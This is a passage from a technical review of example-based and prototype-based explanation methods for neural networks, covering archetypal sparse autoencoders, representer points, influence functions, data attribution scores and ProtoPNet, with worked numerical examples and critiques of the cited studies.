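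Too many archetypes can make the weights arbitrary. For the numbers 0 to 4, archetypes at 0 and 4 fit perfectly, and the number 1 is 75 per cent 0 and 25 per cent 4. A third archetype can't improve the fit, so the algorithm may leave it anywhere. If it ends up at 2, the number 1 could equally be half 0 and half 2.

A network's accuracy doesn't always determine how many archetypes to use, either. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, the polytopal classifier of Wedenborg and colleagues was 98.1 per cent accurate whether it used 10 or 25 archetypes. On 100 classes from ImageNet, accuracy varied little from 100 archetypes upwards. The same image may therefore have quite different lists of weights in models that perform equally well. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, going from 10 to 25 archetypes did improve accuracy, so using only 10 evidently lost something useful.

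The joint problem is non-convex, so the starting point determines which description of the data a user sees. For instance, if the data are the four corners of the square and there are two archetypes, placing the archetypes at (0, 0) and (4, 4) gives a total squared error of 16. Placing them at (0, 2) and (4, 2) gives the same error, and no pair does better. The corner (4, 0) is half of each archetype with the first pair, but has its entire weight on (4, 2) with the second.

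Alcacer and colleagues review several ways to choose the starting points. The simplest draws data points at random, while FurthestSum draws only the first at random and then repeatedly adds the point furthest from those already chosen. Starting with points that are far apart makes the algorithm less likely to stop at a poor solution, but it gives no basis for choosing between equally good solutions.

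In practice, different random starts may still lead to similar archetypes. van Dijk and colleagues ran AAnet 50 times with different random seeds for each MNIST digit. Archetypes from different runs correlated more strongly with each other than with random images of the same digit. They conclude that AAnet finds the same archetypes reliably. This is encouraging because the network learns its latent space anew in each run. But random images are a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include the weights of individual cases.

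### Dictionaries that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a representation by a few directions from a large dictionary, have been much less stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on the same data four times, changing only the random seed. They paired each direction, or concept, in one dictionary with one in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. An average of one means the dictionaries are the same, and zero means the paired concepts are unrelated.

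On DINOv2, the vision transformer from the study of Minkowski sums, a widely used type of sparse autoencoder called TopK scored only 0.54. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had a best match in another run with a similarity of only 0.58. Fel and colleagues infer that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run. The average score alone doesn't show this, because it would also be 0.54 if every concept had a mediocre match.

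Fel and colleagues' *archetypal sparse autoencoder* requires each concept to be a convex combination of data points, a constraint borrowed from archetypal analysis. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place concepts anywhere in the space, including in directions with no data. DINOv2 produces over 250 million tokens from ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the tokens as 32,000 cluster averages and build the concepts from those. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each concept lie a small distance outside the convex hull of these averages.

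They compared the methods on DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 concepts. The last column of the table gives one minus the cosine similarity between each concept and its nearest real token, averaged over the concepts.

| Method | Stability | *R*² | Distance from real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.542 | 0.895 | 0.551 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 0.893 | 0.060 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 0.555 | 0.087 |

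RA-SAE is far more stable than TopK and reconstructs the tokens almost as well. Its concepts also lie close to real tokens, so images that illustrate them are easier to find.

It is less clear why the stability improves. Fel and colleagues prove a limit on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ when the data change slightly. But even for identical data, this limit is no tighter than the one implied by the dictionaries' maximum size, so it doesn't explain the result. In their published code, each concept starts at one of the fixed cluster averages. If the four runs used the same averages in the same order, they started from the same dictionary, which may explain some of the stability. Starting each run from a different random mixture of the averages would test this.

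Stability also doesn't establish faithfulness. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its concepts from data points, is the most stable of the three but misses almost half of the variation in the tokens. A program that returned the same 2,000 directions for every network would get a perfect stability score of 1, much as pixel distance always returns the same neighbours. Any strong constraint leaves fewer possible answers, which can agree with each other without reflecting what the network computes.

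Fel and colleagues therefore also compared the concepts with the weights of the models' classification heads. For each class, they found the concept whose direction best matched the class's row of weights, then averaged the closeness of these matches across classes. They call this score plausibility, although it measures agreement with the model's weights, not whether people find the concepts convincing. With 32,000 concepts on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the loosest version of RA-SAE scored 0.56 and TopK scored 0.17. With 512 concepts, the same version of RA-SAE scored 0.12 and TopK again scored 0.17. The result depends on dictionary size and the amount of relaxation, both of which the analyst chooses.

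Another test used collages of four objects, such as gems. Each method was given as many concepts as there were kinds of object, then scored on whether a single concept could detect each kind. On DINOv2, RA-SAE was right 94 per cent of the time and TopK 81 per cent. If there are 20 kinds, a detector that always answers "absent" is right 80 per cent of the time, so TopK may have learned little about the separate objects. RA-SAE's higher score is good evidence that the constraint helps to recover what is in the images, but the test didn't measure whether a classifier uses those objects to reach its decision.

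Instability is more informative than stability here, because it can rule out an interpretation. If two runs reconstruct the tokens equally well with different dictionaries, neither dictionary can be the only correct list of the network's concepts. Both may still describe the network accurately, just as the centre of the square is the midpoint of either diagonal. But a user who has seen only one run can't conclude that the network uses that run's second most important concept to recognise rabbits.

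## Can the weights name the training examples that caused a decision?

SimplEx can give a large weight to a patient whom the network never trained on, so its weights can't identify the training examples behind a decision. Two other methods score every example in the training set. Representer points split each logit into one contribution per training example, and influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the network had trained without a given example.

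### A logit as a sum over the training set

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the way training sets the weights of the linear head. Training minimises the average *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, over the *n* training examples. Yeh and colleagues add an L2 penalty, which is *λ* times the sum of the head's squared weights and discourages large weights. At a *stationary point*, where the slope of this total is zero, the pull of the training examples on the head exactly balances the pull of the penalty. The head's weights must then be a weighted sum of the training examples' latent representations, so the logits of a new case with representation *h* are

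*y* = *α*₁(*h*₁ · *h*) + … + *α*ₙ(*h*ₙ · *h*),  with *α*ᵢ = −(1 / 2*λn*) × ∂*L*ᵢ/∂*y*ᵢ.

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on training example *i* and *y*ᵢ are its logits, so *α*ᵢ contains one number per class. Each term of the sum is the *representer value* of one training example.

The first factor, *α*ᵢ, depends on how badly the network fits the training example. With the usual loss for classifiers, the factor for each class is proportional to the target (one for the labelled class and zero for the others) minus the predicted probability. If the network gives a training image of a 9 a 99 per cent probability of being a 9, the factor for "9" is proportional to 0.01. For an untidy 9 with a probability of 60 per cent, it is proportional to 0.4, so the untidy image counts 40 times as much if both images are equally similar to the case being explained. For a training image of a 4 with a 30 per cent probability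 of being a 9, it is proportional to −0.3, so the image lowers the "9" logit of any case that resembles it. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory.

The second factor, *h*ᵢ · *h*, measures the similarity between the training example and the new case. It is a dot product, so it also grows with the lengths of the two vectors. Unlike the weights in SimplEx, representer values can be negative and need not add up to one.

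If the conditions hold, the sum equals the logits exactly, because it is only another way of writing the head's weights. But an example's share of the sum is not the same as the effect of removing that example. Suppose a head has a single weight *θ*, *λ* is 0.05, and the training set consists of two identical examples with latent number 1 and target output 1. With the loss ½(*θ* − 1)², training gives *θ* ≈ 0.91. For a new case with latent number 1, each training example has a representer value of about 0.45, half of the output. Deleting one example leaves the average loss as the same function of *θ*, so retraining gives the same weight and the output does not change.

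Ordinary networks rarely meet the conditions, so Yeh and colleagues take a trained network and retrain only its head, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's original outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the probabilities computed from the sums correlated almost perfectly with the actual ones. But most of the probabilities were close to zero or one, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

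They also used the method to find wrong labels. They flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs and checked the images with the largest *α*ᵢ first. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy. This is useful for cleaning data, but *α*ᵢ by itself ranks training images only by how little probability the network gives their labels. The test doesn't involve any particular decision, so it can't show that representer values identify the training examples that caused one.

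### Why the sum fitted so badly in SimplEx's tests

When Crabbé and colleagues measured SimplEx's precision, representer points were the baseline that predicted the logits worse than guessing the average, with an *R*² of about −7 on the handwritten digits and about −66 million on the cancer data.

Crabbé and colleagues offer two explanations. The theorem requires a sum over the whole training set, but they summed only over the corpus, which held less than 2 per cent of the training examples in both tests. The theorem also requires a stationary point, which the training of deep networks rarely reaches. Yeh and colleagues reach one by retraining the head separately, a step that Crabbé and colleagues do not describe.

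The penalty may explain why the cancer result was so much worse. The formula divides by 2*λ*, so it multiplied the examples' contributions by 5 for the digits network, where *λ* was 0.1, and by 50,000 for the cancer network, where *λ* was 0.00001. These large contributions mostly cancel over the full training set at a stationary point. With a small sample or a head that isn't fully trained, they don't, and the remainder is multiplied by the same factor. Errors 10,000 times larger would make the squared error 100 million times larger. The actual difference was about eight million times, which is close enough given how different the two networks are.

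The training loss in Crabbé and colleagues' paper adds up the examples' losses instead of averaging them, and penalises the length of the weight vector instead of its square. If their code does the same, the representer formula needs a different constant.

The theorem's conditions did not hold, so the failure does not refute it. The failure does rule out applying the formula to an unmodified network, or to a handful of patients whom a doctor knows. A small corpus is an advantage in SimplEx, but in this formula it leaves out most of the sum.

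### The same examples for a whole class

Retraining the head is also a problem, because the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method could count as built-in rather than post-hoc for this reason. To test how much the penalty matters, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, explained the same CIFAR-10 image with four values of *λ*, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and compared the three highest-ranked training images for each value. The three images for the smallest *λ* did not appear in any of the other lists.

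They also found that the method hardly distinguishes between cases of the same class. For four different test images with the same predicted class, it returned the same three training images in the same order. This is probably because *α*ᵢ varies far more between training images than the similarities do between test images of one class. If two training images have factors of 0.9 and 0.1, the second can rank above the first only if the test image is more than nine times as similar to the second as to the first. Such differences are rare because training draws the images of a class together in latent space.

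This casts doubt on one of the more striking examples in the original paper. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that mistook 12 of 181 test images of antelopes for deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for all 12. Each showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that training on these labels led the network to suppress "antelope". That may be right, but the same four images might rank just as high for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If so, the four images can't explain why it got these 12 wrong. Correcting the four labels and retraining would test the explanation directly.

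Sui and colleagues propose a variant that needs no penalty. It shifts the head's weights a small step away from their trained values and writes the step back as a sum over training examples. The variant produced different lists for the four test images, and the lists stayed the same when the size of the step changed. However, the ranking explains only a small part of the logit. The trained head's output equals the shifted head's output plus a small correction, and the variant divides the shifted head's output equally among all training examples, so only the correction affects their ranking.

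### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Influence functions address causation directly by estimating how a decision would change if the network were retrained without a given training example. Retraining once for every example would usually take too much computation, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from robust statistics to estimate the result from the already trained network.

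The idea is to change the weight of one training example *z* in the average loss by a tiny amount and calculate how fast the network's parameters *θ* respond. Removing one of *n* examples reduces its weight by 1/*n*, which gives

change in *θ* ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) contains the slope of the loss on a training example *z* for each parameter. The *Hessian* *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. Multiplying the inverse of *H* by ∇*L*(*z*) gives a vector whose dot product with the gradient of the loss on a test case is proportional to the estimated change in that test loss if *z* were removed from training.

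Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how this works. The mean, 4, is the value of *θ* that minimises the average of the losses ½(*θ* − *z*)². For *z* = 10 the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2. The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the rate of change when the 10 has its full weight, and the estimate moves faster as that weight shrinks. For a mean of *n* numbers the true shift is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one, so the error shrinks as *n* grows and is about 0.1 per cent for 1,000 numbers.

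The error can be larger for the loss on a test case. If the test value is 3, the loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5 and its slope is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.5. The loss can't fall that far without going below zero, and it actually stays at 0.5, because 2 is as far from 3 as 4 is.

Influence and representer values both combine a training example's gradient with its relation to the test case, but influence also includes the inverse Hessian, which accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain changes to the weights. Koh and Liang show why this matters, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, but including it reveals that many are harmful because they look quite unlike the test image to the model.

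Koh and Liang then checked the estimates by retraining. They took a linear digit classifier and a test image that it misclassified, then retrained the classifier 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 most influential training images. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. The theory's assumptions hold for such a model because the loss is strictly convex and training can reach its minimum.

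The calculation can be slow and prone to numerical problems in larger networks. Yeh and colleagues needed an average of 267 seconds to compute the influence of all training images on one CIFAR-10 test image. Computing representer values took 0.1 seconds, after about seven seconds of retraining the head. For more than 30 per cent of the test images, every influence score was exactly zero. When the network is almost certain of the right class, the loss is nearly flat, so no single training image seems to have any influence. The method therefore returns no examples for these decisions, even though they probably have the most evidence behind them.

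### Why the estimate fails in deep networks

A deep network's loss is not convex, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) lists several ways this can make the estimate inaccurate. Retraining from another starting point can lead to quite different parameters with a similar loss. The loss can also curve so sharply that a linear estimate is accurate only for very small changes. The Hessian of a large network is also too big to invert, so the software has to approximate the inverse.

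They first studied a small network trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, for which they could calculate the Hessian exactly. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence, which is one if both rank the training examples in the same order and about zero if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, an L2 penalty on all the weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference here, so most of the error came from the straight-line estimate.

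In larger networks, the accuracy also varied widely between test cases. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even actual retraining gave noisy results, partly because training had not fully converged. This noise left no clear effect for the formula to match. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility still unclear, so they re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

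A low correlation with retraining may also occur because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. When the Hessian has no inverse, as in the Iris network without weight decay, the usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small number *δ* to its diagonal. This is the same as adding a penalty to the loss of ½*δ* times the squared distance from the trained parameters. The formula then estimates how the trained network would shift if an example were removed from the loss and the penalty kept the parameters close to their trained values. In the example of the mean, a damping of 1 halves the predicted shift from −1.5 to −0.75.

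Retraining from scratch doesn't keep the network close to its current weights, so the new network may end up with very different ones. A damped estimate may be quite accurate about how the current network would respond to a small adjustment, but it is weaker evidence that the network would have decided differently had it never seen the example. *If influence functions are the answer, then what is the question?* (Bae et al., 2022) is about this problem.

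### Checking the scores by retraining

Removing one example from a large training set often has too small an effect to measure, so researchers usually remove many at once. A *datamodel* predicts a network's output on a test case from which examples were in the network's training set. In the simplest version, every training example has a score, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that ordinary influence functions also assume additivity.

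The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well these sums predict changes in the network's output. The tester retrains the network many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training set, and records how its output on a test case changes. The LDS is the rank correlation between these changes and the predicted ones, averaged over test cases. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits the score to the 2023 paper on TRAK, a method that approximates influence functions with little enough computation for large networks. Other authors trace it to an earlier paper on datamodels.

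According to the influence formula, removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 from the earlier set of four numbers shifts the mean by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or −1.5, respectively.

| Numbers removed | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 10 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is a perfect 1, although each is only half the true shift. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) addresses errors of this kind with a more elaborate formula for groups, which improved the match with retraining in linear models. A high LDS is good evidence that a method can rank removals by their effect, but not that it can predict whether a removal would change the decision, which depends on the size of the effect.

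Random subsets are also a poor test of how a method handles near-identical examples. If two images are copies of each other, a random 1 per cent of the training set includes both only about once in 10,000 draws. A method could be completely wrong about the effect of removing both and still get an excellent LDS.

### Following the whole training run

The most accurate recent results come from methods that do not assume training has reached a minimum. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate the exact rate at which that run's final prediction changes with each training example's weight.

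Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested MAGIC on an image classifier and a language model. The classifier had ten million parameters and was about 90 per cent accurate after training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each setting, they retrained it 300 times, each time leaving out a random part of the data. MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the images removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. One would expect this drop from a straight-line estimate, which gets less accurate as the change gets larger.

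The language model had 92 million parameters and learned to continue children's stories. Its LDS was above 0.99 at both levels, but the scores cover only the last stage of training, in which the already trained model learned from 2,048 more passages. This stage probably changed the model much less than training from scratch would, and a straight-line estimate works better for small changes. The result doesn't show that anyone can trace a language model's output back to its original training data.

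Accuracy at this level takes a lot of computation, because MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by having each one measure a mixture of many predictions, then estimating the individual scores from these measurements. For 500 test images and 100 passes, their method, SPELL, reached an LDS of 0.45 with 1 per cent of the data removed. Using the 100 passes on 100 of the images and estimating the rest from them gave 0.34. SPELL still has only half the accuracy of the full calculation.

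A method can fit influence scores well overall but explain single cases poorly. With the same 100 passes, MAGE, another of their methods, reproduced the full table of influence scores with an error of only 16 per cent of the table's overall size, but its LDS was only 0.34. A few predictions have much larger influence scores than the rest and dominate the overall error, so MAGE can keep that error low by fitting those few well, even if it fits most of the others badly.

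MAGIC's scores also depend on the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Chen and colleagues kept these fixed when they retrained, so that only the removal could affect the result. This is the right comparison for finding what caused one particular network's decision, but a network trained on the same data with other random choices might make the same decision because of different examples. A hospital that wants to know whether a faulty record leads to bad predictions in general would have to repeat the analysis over several training runs.

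### From scores to a short list

Even with perfectly accurate scores, a short list of examples may not explain a decision. Suppose a network prefers "9" to "4" by three logits, and each of 10,000 training images adds 0.0003 to that margin. Removing the top ten would lower the margin by only 0.003, so no short list can account for the decision. But if a single mislabelled image accounts for most of a narrow margin, naming that image is a good explanation.

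The total effect of the listed examples distinguishes these situations, so an explanation should report it next to the margin. The best check is to retrain without exactly those examples, because random removals may never include them all. Retraining without the same number of random images of the same class gives a baseline. If the decision changes only when the listed examples are missing, and does so in several training runs, there is good reason to call them its cause.

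## Does a network built on prototypes explain itself?

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, an image classifier that stores small parts of training images and computes every decision by comparing a new image with them. Fitted mixtures and influence estimates, by contrast, use a separate calculation to link a network's decision to particular cases. If ProtoPNet classifies a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker, the user sees which part of the photograph resembles a stored woodpecker head and which resembles a stored wing.

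Chen and colleagues contrast prototype comparisons with post-hoc methods, because the network uses these comparisons to classify the image. It does use them this way, but a user sees only a few of them, as pictures, and can still misunderstand how the network decided.

### From patches to logits

The main experiments used photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a standard image network, which turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors. Each of these 49 vectors, called a patch, roughly corresponds to one area of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so the network stores 2,000.

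For each prototype *p*ⱼ, the network measures the distance to all 49 patches, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the highest:

*s*ⱼ = max over all patches *z* of log[(‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖² + *ε*)].

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The score is close to zero for a distant patch and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If *ε* is negligible, the photograph's nearest patch is about 0.14 from the first prototype and about 0.55 from the second, or four times as far.

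A linear layer without constants then computes the logit of each class *k* from the scores of all *m* prototypes:

*y*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖₘ*s*ₘ.

In the woodpecker photograph, the head prototype scores 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. With weights of 1, the two would add about 10.9 to the woodpecker logit, and the species' other eight prototypes would add their scores too.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks. On cropped photographs, the ProtoPNets were between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same networks without prototypes. Adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes used in each decision.

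### Replacing prototypes with real patches

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Training minimises

classification loss + *λ*₁*C* − *λ*₂*S*,

where *C* is the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own class, taking the closest pair and averaging over all training images. *S* is the same quantity for the prototypes of other classes. Each image therefore needs at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class, and all its patches should stay away from the other prototypes.

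After this stage, the prototypes are vectors that need not match any real image. The second stage replaces each of them with the nearest patch from the training images of its class:

*p*ⱼ ← the patch *z* that minimises ‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖.

Each prototype is now exactly the latent vector of a real training patch. This avoids a problem with archetypes, which may lie some distance from the images displayed to represent them. It also removes the need for a decoder. The 2017 prototype network compared whole images and used a decoder to visualize its prototypes. According to Chen and colleagues, that decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs.

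The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning by exclusion, such as "this is a woodpecker because it has no sparrow's head".

Moving the prototypes in the second stage could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are at least

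2*m*′ × log[(1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)]

apart. Here *m*′ is the number of prototypes per class, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. They summarise this as covering examples that the network predicted correctly "with some confidence". But with ten prototypes per class, the required gap is at least 13.9 logits however small *δ* is, which means odds of about a million to one between the two classes. The bound is probably very loose, since a tiny movement should have a tiny effect. In any case, the theorem concerns what the replacement costs in accuracy. It has no bearing on whether the explanations are faithful, because the finished network computes with the replaced prototypes.

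### What the design guarantees

Each logit is exactly the sum of the weighted scores. Deleting a prototype and rerunning the network changes each logit by exactly that prototype's contribution, whereas deleting a patient from a SimplEx corpus does not change the prediction. The claim that the model decides by comparing the input with stored cases is therefore true of ProtoPNet's last two layers, but the convolutional layers that produce the patches are as opaque as those in any other network.

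The fact that a prototype came from a particular photograph does not show that the network's decisions depended on that photograph. If the photograph that supplied a woodpecker-head prototype had been missing from the training set, the second stage would have picked the next nearest patch, perhaps from a very similar photograph, and the network might then have made all the same decisions.

The user doesn't see the sum, though. An explanation typically shows a few prototypes, places each next to a part of the new image and describes the two as similar. Each of these steps can go wrong even when the sum is correct.

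### When the displayed prototypes point the wrong way

Suppose a network has four prototypes for each of two classes, and the explanation shows the three largest contributions.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed contributions | 3 and 3 | 5 |
| Hidden contributions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, 1 and 1 |
| Sum of displayed contributions | 6 | 5 |
| Full sum | 7 | 8 |

Class A leads 6 to 5 in the display, but the network outputs class B by 8 to 7. All three displayed numbers are correct and the network used each of them, but it is a mistake to treat them as the whole decision. A wrapper box has the same problem when it shows only some of the neighbours that voted.

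An explanation of a single decision can fix this by adding one line with the total of the hidden contributions for each class, here 1 for A and 3 for B. The reader then knows the full result, but not what the hidden prototypes look like.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, set a stricter standard, under which the displayed facts must guarantee the same class for any other image that shares them. Their example is a network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

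| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image's score | Second image's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image gets a logit of 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. If the explanation shows only the highest-scoring prototype, it amounts to "this is a royal penguin because it has a royal's beak". The second image has the same highest-scoring prototype with the same score, so it gets the same explanation, even though its logits are 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal" and the network classifies it as an emperor.

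### Facts that guarantee a decision

An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the predicted class, so every image for which the facts hold must receive the same prediction. Soria and colleagues also want the set to be minimal, meaning that dropping any fact would lose the guarantee.

The simplest method reveals the prototype scores from highest to lowest. Each hidden score must then lie between zero and the lowest score revealed so far. For each rival class, the method assumes the hidden scores that would help that class most, and it stops when the predicted class would still beat every rival.

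For the first penguin, revealing the score for the royal's beak leaves the other four scores anywhere between 0 and 8, so "emperor" could still have a much higher logit than "royal". Revealing the second-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, limits the remaining three to at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the black back also score 3 and the crests score 0. The logits are then 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so the two revealed scores are enough to guarantee the "royal" prediction.

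The second score is evidence for the wrong species. It belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak that evidence is, and all the scores below it must be weaker still. A display limited to prototypes of the predicted class would omit it. In the example with classes A and B, the guarantee requires seven of the eight scores, since six still allow a tie.

A second method uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a patch is 0.2 away from the prototype of the royal's beak, which is 1 away from the prototype of the emperor's beak. The patch must then be between 0.8 and 1.2 away from the emperor's prototype, so by ProtoPNet's formula its score there is between 0.53 and 0.94. The same known distance also limits the patch's distances to many other prototypes. The method adds pairs of a patch and a prototype until the class is certain, then tries to remove each pair. A third method treats each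 known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and encloses the intersection of these spheres in a smaller sphere.

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and computed the average size of these explanations. The pairs in this table come from the triangle inequality.

| Dataset | Scores needed, correct decisions | Scores needed, wrong decisions | Pairs needed, correct decisions | Pairs needed, wrong decisions |
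|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB-200 birds | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the network had only one patch per image, so counting patch-prototype pairs is the same as counting scores. The triangle inequality cut the explanation there from about 37 items to seven. It didn't help on the bird images, where the method needed 671 pairs to explain a correct decision and all 98,000 pairs of 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes to explain a wrong one. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can read explanations this long, but they regard the length as a finding about prototype networks rather than a flaw in their method.

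The calculations are also slow, although they avoid the general-purpose solvers that formal methods for pixels usually require. The search time grows with the square of the explanation's length. Soria and colleagues applied the geometric methods to only five images per class on most datasets. The sphere-based method exceeded a two-day limit on some of the datasets with larger images.

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which they take to show ten prototypes, are misleading, because the average number of scores needed was above ten on every dataset except MNIST. The averages don't establish this, since an average of 12.3 for correctly classified cars is compatible with many cars needing fewer than ten. The check also covers every combination of scores in the permitted range, including combinations that no photograph could produce. The second penguin, for instance,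 is an invented list of scores. The reported numbers of scores are therefore upper limits on what a guarantee requires. The results do show that ten prototypes often fail to prove the decision, which is a less serious fault than pointing to the wrong class.

Soria and colleagues also suggest that a long explanation could signal uncertainty, because wrong decisions needed longer ones. That may be right, but wrong decisions probably also have narrower margins, and a narrow margin by itself makes a guarantee harder to reach. Reading the margin off the logits takes no extra computation, so explanation length is worth calculating only if it predicts errors better than the margin does.

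### Networks with fewer prototypes

Another way to shorten the explanation is to use fewer prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIPNet. In ProtoPool, several classes can share a prototype, so a single prototype of a striped wing could serve many species. ProtoPool scores a prototype by its highest similarity to any image patch minus its average similarity over all patches, which favours prototypes that match one place rather than the whole image.

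PIPNet treats each number in a patch's latent vector as the score of one prototype, so it has no prototype vectors. A softmax pushes each patch towards a single prototype, and training encourages two altered versions of the same patch to activate the same prototype. All weights in the last layer are positive or zero, so PIPNet can't reason by exclusion.

Schlinge and colleagues trained each network four times on the bird photographs. They measured how many prototypes the finished network used and how many were active in an average image. They counted a prototype as active if its score was more than a tenth of the highest score in that image.

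| Network | Accuracy (per cent) | Prototypes used | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0 | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet's last layer also had about one negative weight for every four positive ones. Schlinge and colleagues had started the weights between prototypes and other classes at zero instead of −0.5, because otherwise they could not get most of these weights to zero, but training still produced negative weights. On a dataset where the network had to recognise the visible attributes of animals, there were almost as many negative weights as positive ones. An explanation that shows only what supports the decision would leave out much of what the negative weights contribute.

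The table does not rank the best versions of each design. Schlinge and colleagues used the same settings for all three networks where possible, and the accuracies on birds and cars were mostly five to ten points below those in the original papers. For PIPNet, they used a 7 by 7 grid of patches instead of the original 28 by 28. Still, such details can't easily explain a difference as large as the one between 1,348 active prototypes and 68.

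PIPNet gives the shortest explanations, but "this looks like that" no longer literally describes what the network computes. A ProtoPNet prototype is the latent vector of a particular training patch, and the network measures the distance to it. PIPNet has no stored patch to compare with. The training images that illustrate a prototype are those that activate it strongly, and someone has to find them after training.

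### Similar to the network, but not to a viewer

A small distance in latent space shows that the convolutional layers produced similar vectors, but not why. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype-based models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that a match between a patch and a prototype doesn't show whether the network relied on shape, colour or texture. A viewer who sees two heads will assume that the network matched them as heads.

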